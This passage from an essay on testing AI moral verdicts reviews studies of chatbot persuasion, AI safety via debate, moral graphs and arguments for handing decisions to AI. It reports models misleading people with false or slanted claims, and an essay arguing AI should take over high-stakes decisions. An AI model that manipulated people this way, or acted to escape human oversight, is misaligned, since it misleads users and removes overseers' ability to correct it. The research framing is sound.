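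Very large changes were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. If the model was equally likely to argue either way, there is about a 70% chance that it argued against the theory when someone moved that far. Costello and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, but it appeared again in their fourth experiment. Evaluators might therefore learn more from people who abandon a confident verdict than from people who barely cross the midpoint.

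People's opinions of the conversation did not reveal which AI was misleading. In the first experiment, those who heard the case for the conspiracy theory rated the AI's arguments as stronger than the other group did (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and rated the AI as about equally unbiased. Their trust in generative AI also rose slightly more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37. An evaluator who relied on approval would have preferred the misleading version. This may be partly because people had picked theories they half believed, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

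These differences were modest. Costello and colleagues also report an analysis of all four experiments together in which the debunking AI got the better ratings, which conflicts with their summary. Still, none of their results suggests that people reliably disapprove of an AI that has just misled them.

### What could play the part of accuracy in ethics?

The accuracy instruction cut the share of clearly false claims in GPT-4o's arguments for conspiracy theories from 22.8% to 5.9%, and cut the effect of those arguments by roughly two-thirds. Debunking remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without the instruction. When the researchers asked it to promote conspiracy theories, it lowered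 belief in them by 14 points.

Evaluators should give the same instruction in an endorsement test, because it would get rid of the invented accident. But it would do little about a bad moral argument in the gearbox case, where nobody disputes the facts. A model defending the seller could accurately say that the buyer was free to ask about faults, and the dispute is over how much that matters.

Telling the model to use only sound moral reasons wouldn't solve the problem. GPT-4o could follow the instruction to be accurate because it had a fairly good idea of which claims about aircraft trails were false, and the researchers could check its claims. But evaluators couldn't check whether a moral reason is sound without already having the answer they hoped to get from the test.

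Consistency is a more practical requirement than accuracy, but a weaker one. The evaluators could tell the model to use only reasons that it would also apply in other cases, then test it on a new case. They could do this with the argument about rules that it gave Greg, for example. This would remove some opportunistic arguments, but a strict utilitarian and a strict deontologist can both be consistent and still reach opposite verdicts on the bridge case.

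The model's reasons also need to be complete. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories under the accuracy instruction, its effect was still 64% as large as the standard model's, apparently because it chose true statements that left a false impression. Moral arguments are just as easy to slant, as the case of the nurse who left her shift early showed. Instructing the model to include the strongest opposing consideration would help, although a model aiming only to persuade could still state it weakly.

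Some models might refuse to defend a verdict they reject, as GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories. Such refusals are welcome on factual questions, but in an endorsement test the evaluators would have no arguments for the opposite verdict and would learn only which side the model takes.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Most of these experiments asked people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary life. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

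Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

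This is reassuring about covert political influence, but less so about the endorsement test. The evaluators secure attention themselves by choosing the question and having every dissenter read the reply. Their test looks much more like Kalla's open conversation than like the eight weeks he studied.

The comparison also doesn't show that hidden persuasion is weaker per argument. Few people discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day, so many participants may have read only a few slanted sentences in two months. Moral questions might come up more often, since people bring chatbots their own quarrels and family troubles. The experiment does show that an influence can be large without being secret, so evaluators who looked only for concealed aims would have focused on the chatbot that had less influence.

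### Would the change survive disclosure?

If people's approval is worth little when they don't know what happened, the natural remedy is to tell them. Anthropic applies a version of this idea to Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for the model, treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

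It is sensible for a model to influence people only in ways it would be comfortable disclosing, because it can apply this rule before sending a reply. The rule is less useful to outside evaluators because it relies on the model's moral judgment, which is what they are trying to assess. A model that saw nothing wrong with flattery, for example, would be comfortable disclosing it. Evaluators would do better to tell the person about the influence themselves and check whether the person still holds the new verdict.

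*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) suggests that the effect of disclosure on persuasion depends on what people are told. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Among people who received no disclosure, support rose by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying that the chatbot was AI made no real difference (13.1 points), presumably because nearly everyone already knew. Support rose by only 6.3 points among people who also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

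People who had seen the instructions argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, so they may have discounted good points along with bad ones. We therefore can't conclude that half of the original effect was manipulation. They also learned about the aim before the conversation, which changes how people listen, whereas Ruth would learn about it afterwards and have to reconsider a view she already held.

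A warning doesn't always weaken persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) told some believers in conspiracy theories beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The debunking worked about as well as it did without the warning, though they had designed the experiment to detect a halving of the effect and could have missed a smaller drop. Forbidding the AI to use evidence and arguments did weaken the effect substantially. The two results may differ because the British participants also learned that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose. Or people who have heard strong evidence may not care much why someone gave it to them.

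The most encouraging evidence comes from corrections made in the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories. After the version of GPT-4o without safeguards had raised people's belief, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and another conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points. In the fourth experiment, the effect of debunking persisted after a correction of any false claims the debunking model had made. So, unlike changes in belief that rested mostly on facts, those that rested on falsehoods did not hold up once people learned the truth.

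But the misled participants ended up 5.8 points below where they had started, so the correction had a persuasive effect beyond undoing the first conversation. The correction also came from a model, and it worked as a check because the researchers knew which claims were false. If the evaluators told Ruth that the model had exaggerated the importance of the warm afternoon, though, they would be taking a side in the argument they were trying to judge.

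An influence can also persist after it is disclosed, even if it gave people no reasons. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical form about end-of-life medical care, with one option already selected. They told participants about this default, either before or after they chose, and let them revise their decisions. The default still influenced what people chose. Ruth might likewise keep a verdict the model manipulated her into accepting, because she had since thought of her own reasons for it. The people in Sweden easily found reasons for answers they had never given.

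Suppose that half of all switches come from good reasons and half from manipulation, and that 90% of the well-reasoned switches and 50% of the manipulated ones survive disclosure. Of 100 people who switched, 45 who had good reasons and 25 who were manipulated would keep their new verdict. Surviving disclosure would therefore raise the probability that someone had a good reason from 50% to 64%. That is far better than the 51% for approval in the earlier example, but more than a third of the people who kept their new verdict would still have reached it through manipulation.

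The evaluators can also disclose only what they know. They can show Ruth the model's instructions, admit that an accident never happened, or let her read the nineteen drafts the model rejected. It is much harder to tell her why a model with no secret instructions chose one argument over another. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies. If that training has taught a model to say whatever people find convincing, the evaluators may have no instruction to reveal.

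## How could the test be made stronger, and what would passing it justify?

Telling Ruth how the model chose its argument would work best alongside the other remedies, such as control groups and new cases, because each catches a different kind of misleading result. No experiment seems to have combined them all.

### A stronger protocol

Suppose the evaluators run the gearbox case again with 1,500 people. They decide in advance which results would support the model's verdict, and they exclude anyone with a stake in the answer, such as used-car dealers. The test then has five steps.

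1. Everyone reads about the sale, gives a verdict, and writes down their reason and how confident they are.
2. A computer randomly assigns each person to read an argument that the seller acted wrongly, an equally able argument that he did nothing wrong, or no argument. Readers know that people wrote some of the arguments and models wrote the others, but not who wrote theirs.
3. Everyone gives a second verdict.
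4. Everyone judges four new cases. The point about the hidden fault applies to two of them and not to the other two.
5. A month later, everyone gives a third verdict. Those who read an argument then learn that chance decided which side they saw. They read the writer's instructions and the opposing argument, and give a final verdict.

The random assignment includes people who agreed with the model at first, so some who condemned the seller now read a good case for him. In step 5, the third verdict shows how many people returned to their earlier view on their own, and the final one shows how many changed their minds after learning what had happened.

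The table gives two sets of invented results. "Defenders" are people who first said the seller did nothing wrong, and "condemners" are people who first said he acted wrongly.

| Measure | Supports the model's verdict | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders who switch after reading the case against the seller | 45% | 45% |
| Condemners who switch after reading the case for him | 15% | 40% |
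| People on either side who switch without an argument | 10% | 10% |
| New cases judged as the case against him implies, by its readers and by people who read nothing | 80% and 60% | 62% and 60% |
| Converts to "wrong" who keep that verdict to the end | 75% | 45% |
| Converts to "not wrong" who keep that verdict to the end | 40% | 45% |

The basic endorsement test would give both outcomes the same score, 45%. In the better outcome, the argument against the seller converts 35 percentage points more readers than no argument does, while the argument for him converts only 5 points more. Readers can also apply the reason to new cases, and most converts keep their verdict after seeing the opposing argument. In the worse outcome, a good writer can win converts to either verdict, and readers learn almost nothing they can apply to a new case.

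Real results would often be mixed. If the argument against the seller persuaded far more people but didn't help anyone with the new cases, people might have switched out of sympathy for the buyer. If few people switched in either direction, the evaluators would have learned little about who was right. They would also need dozens of cases, with several arguments on each side from different writers.

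Even the better outcome wouldn't prove that the model's verdicts are right. When nearly all participants share a prejudice, an argument that appeals to it will persuade more people, more of them will stay persuaded, and they will apply it consistently to new cases. A defence of slavery might have done well on every line of the table in 1688. Evaluators can recruit people from varied backgrounds, but control groups can't correct an error that everyone in the sample makes.

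### What if two models argue it out?

In this protocol, people read the two arguments a month apart, and neither writer can answer the other. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a more direct contest as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two AI systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true, useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

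An example from mathematics shows how a judge could get the right answer to a question well beyond their own ability. Suppose one system gives a total for the number of primes below a billion, along with a count for each half of the range. The judge can't count them, but can check whether any single number is prime. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opposing system identifies which. The first system then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and the process repeats. After about 30 rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge checks it.

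Moral disagreements can narrow in a similar way. Two models debating the car sale might agree that a seller needn't mention a visible dent and mustn't lie about the mileage, and disagree only about whether the seller may keep quiet about a fault the buyer had no way to discover. But Ruth can't check that point the way she could check whether a number is prime. She still has to make a moral judgment, so debate will help only if she is more reliable on the narrow question than on the broad one.

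*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier. Good judges can follow arguments they would never have thought of, but prejudiced judges may reward whichever debater appeals to their prejudice.

In the latest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence, both before and after seeing arguments from AI. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. For another group, a single copy argued for one of the statements, as in the basic endorsement test, and accuracy did not change reliably (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

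This is modest evidence for letting people hear both sides. Guessing would be right half the time, and with roughly 90 people in the debate group, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about 10 points either way. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. When the researchers tested a similar group on a related statement that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, which was not reliably better than chance. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over, but the result is also compatible with no benefit.

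Their results do support recording people's confidence. Judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis.

Debate doesn't remove the influence of style. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that when 369 people judged detective stories, rhetorical tricks such as jargon and padding moved their verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

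Most debate experiments also differ from the endorsement test in what the judge lacks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), researchers have often studied judges who lack decisive evidence. Ruth, by contrast, has all the facts about the car and has to decide which verdict they support.

At least one study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), has tried debate on questions without an answer key, most of them taken from collections of moral dilemmas. Four models debated 145 questions, but the judge was another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, not a person. When the debaters took turns, Haiku tended to favour whichever spoke second. It also chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. That could be because the better side usually won or because Haiku's own leanings decided most of the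 debates, and without an answer key the researchers couldn't measure its accuracy.

They found that models were more persuasive when they defended the verdict they had given before the debate. If one model writes both arguments about the gearbox, the argument for its own verdict may just be better written, and the evaluators could mistake that for a better verdict. To avoid this, evaluators could ask people or models that really hold the opposite verdict to write the case for it. The finding may not carry over to human judges, since Haiku may have shared the debaters' leanings, but the precaution takes little effort.

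### Asking whether someone became wiser

A judge in a debate decides which side is right. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) instead asked people whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. They used the answers to build a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation. They hope developers will train models on it.

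The participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three messages that a chatbot might receive. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one asked what weapons the rioters had used on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what a chatbot should consider in its reply and turned their answers into short descriptions of values.

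GPT-4 then wrote stories about people moving from one of these values to another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers added an arrow to the graph. They used "wiser" to mean that the new value clarified what had really mattered about the old one, or balanced it against something else that mattered.

In the parent's case, for example, participants thought it was a gain to move from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity. In GPT-4's story, the parent had wanted discipline for the sake of achievement and personal growth, then realised that curiosity could be a stronger motive for both. Participants did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, which is a separate concern. The finished graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small loop, where the arrows lead back to the starting point.

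Afterwards, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise. According to the main text, 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix instead says that 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own. That would be a striking result for the endorsement test, because those people would have accepted someone else's judgment over theirs. But someone can think an election was fair and still prefer the losing candidate. The main text's more modest claim is safer because it matches what the researchers asked.

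The moral graph has one advantage over asking Ruth whether she approves of her own change of mind. The people who judge a change haven't gone through it, so they have no change of their own to defend. But they have read a persuasive story about it. The researchers had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain, and they acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results.

A two-sided control would show how much the storytelling affects people's judgments. GPT-4 could also write about a parent who moves from curiosity to discipline after realising that a curious child who never finishes anything achieves very little. If a majority called that a gain in wisdom too, the original arrow from discipline to curiosity would be little evidence that curiosity is the wiser value.

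The graph also produced a result that seems to fit Mill's view. Among women who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the ranking as more people voted, even though those women's votes had no extra weight. This is only one example, but it suggests that people who haven't had an experience can sometimes recognise what others learned from it.

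### Predicting what people would conclude

Evaluators could avoid rewarding persuasion by asking the model to forecast people's verdicts instead of arguing for its own. Suppose 60% of people condemn the seller at first, and the model predicts that 75% will do so after a day of hearing other people argue both sides. The evaluators hold the discussions, and 72% condemn him. The model's forecast was off by 3 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 12. If the model did this well on many cases, its forecasts would seem to reflect which considerations people find decisive, and it would have had no chance to influence anyone's verdict.

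Some researchers would go much further than a day of discussion. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests defining the right answer as the one a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think and help avoiding their biases. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's similar idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Klingefjord and colleagues object that this treats people as black boxes. They would rather give a model an explicit map of people's values that anyone can inspect.

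A model could predict all the judgments people would reach with more information without reasoning about ethics as well as they do. Con artists, for example, are good at predicting what people will conclude from a story. A model could forecast accurately by modeling people's biases, and its forecast would then be no more trustworthy than the way people reach those judgments.

The difficulty gets worse over longer periods. In 1688, an accurate forecast of what Pennsylvania's Quakers would think of slavery a year later would have shown little change. An accurate forecast for ninety years later would have shown them forbidding their members to own slaves. The longer forecast would have been a much better guide to what was right, but nobody alive in 1688 could have checked it.

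### Can a good record cover cases people can't check?

Suppose the model passes the stronger test on the gearbox case. People who now understand why the seller acted wrongly no longer need to rely on the model's verdict, but the result gives everyone else some reason to accept it. A defender of the test might hope that passing also gives people a reason to trust the model when nobody can follow its reasoning.

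1. In many past disagreements that people could examine closely, the model's verdict turned out to be better.
2. A new disagreement is like the past ones, except that people can't check the model's reasons.
3. So the model's verdict is probably better this time too.

If the model passed on 50 out of 50 randomly chosen cases, the evaluators could be about 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 6% of cases like those. People trust doctors and pilots on similar grounds. Enoch argued that people should sometimes defer to a more reliable moral adviser, and the model's record might show that it is one.

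The second step is the weak point. The evaluators scored all 50 cases by whether people came to understand the model's reasons and accept its verdict. If nobody could understand the model's reasons in a case, that case could not count in the model's favour, so the record contains no successes of the kind the argument depends on.

Suppose one model gives the better verdict on both easy and hard cases. Another has learned from people's ratings to give verdicts that people still accept after examining them, but it does no better than chance on cases nobody can examine. Both would pass all 50 cases, so the evaluators could not tell which one they had. The difference would matter a great deal once people relied on the model for harder questions.

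Evaluators can narrow this gap by having the model record its verdicts on cases that take people an hour, a month or a year to work through, such as a hospital's rules for allocating donated organs, and then having people do the work. It would be reasonable to trust the model somewhat beyond the hardest level tested if its verdicts held up in about 90% of cases at every level, but not if the share fell from 90% to 80% and then to 65% as the cases got harder.

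Klingefjord and colleagues hope that checking can keep up with much more capable AI. A superintelligent system could add new values and arrows to the moral graph, and people, or weaker systems that people can check, could then check these additions. But if people and the weaker systems share a blind spot, the checks won't reveal it.

A good record could justify more limited kinds of trust much sooner. If a model that had passed many tests disagreed with a doctor about whether to withhold a diagnosis from a patient, the doctor would have good reason to think again or ask a colleague before acting, without having to accept a verdict they couldn't understand.

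### Should AI make the decisions?

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes well beyond advice and argues that humanity should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay's main reasons are that AI could become more virtuous and more intelligent than people, and fast enough to handle very rapid change. It also argues that the AI should be willing to revise its values in response to moral arguments, because locking in today's values could make people's mistakes permanent.

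The essay sets demanding conditions for any handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, that its preferences are stable, and that it is good at philosophy. Evidence of its philosophical ability could include surveys of professional philosophers. The AI should also do well on lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. Then, for a period, people should make the high-stakes decisions, mostly in consultation with AI.

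Bentham's Bulldog doesn't require people to accept the AI's moral conclusions, and predicts that they often wouldn't, because people rarely take expert testimony on such matters seriously. The essay adds that people might not act on the answers even if they believed them. If that is right, the endorsement test would reject some of the AI's most valuable verdicts. But the proposed conditions leave part of the problem unsolved. Running a company well is not much evidence of good judgment about which future populations should exist, one of the questions the essay raises. Asking philosophers to assess the AI would again make human judgment the standard.

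The essay compares handing decisions over to an AI with representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them. But voters can remove their representatives, whereas people may not be able to overrule an AI, even one that is willing to change its own mind.

Anthropic takes a more cautious position in Claude's constitution. Askell and colleagues hope that where Claude sees further than people do, it can help them see better. But for now they want Claude to prioritize not undermining human oversight over its own ethical judgment, even when it is confident in its reasoning. They reason that training is imperfect, so any version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Claude can disagree and doesn't have to obey every instruction, but it shouldn't act to stop the appropriate people from checking or halting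 it.

They also want this commitment to hold even if someone convinces Claude that ethics requires otherwise. The worry is much like the one about Ruth, since a model can also accept a bad argument. Bentham's Bulldog wants AI to change its priorities in response to good moral arguments, but someone would have to check that the arguments were good.

The question became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, much as in the track-record argument, that once AI is demonstrably better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars,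 which they say should replace most human driving once statistics show the cars are safer.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wants people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control of AI.

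*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that Mills's report in Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products. Axios stood by the report. Castro suggests that the leaders may disagree less in practice than in their rhetoric.

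The comparison with self-driving cars works best for decisions whose results people can count. Anyone can compare crash rates without understanding how a car steers, but there is no similar count of wrong moral verdicts. As his reply shows, Amodei also thinks that better decisions wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. The members of Nadia's football club could agree that a model had judged her case better than they did and still want their own committee to decide what happens to the coach.
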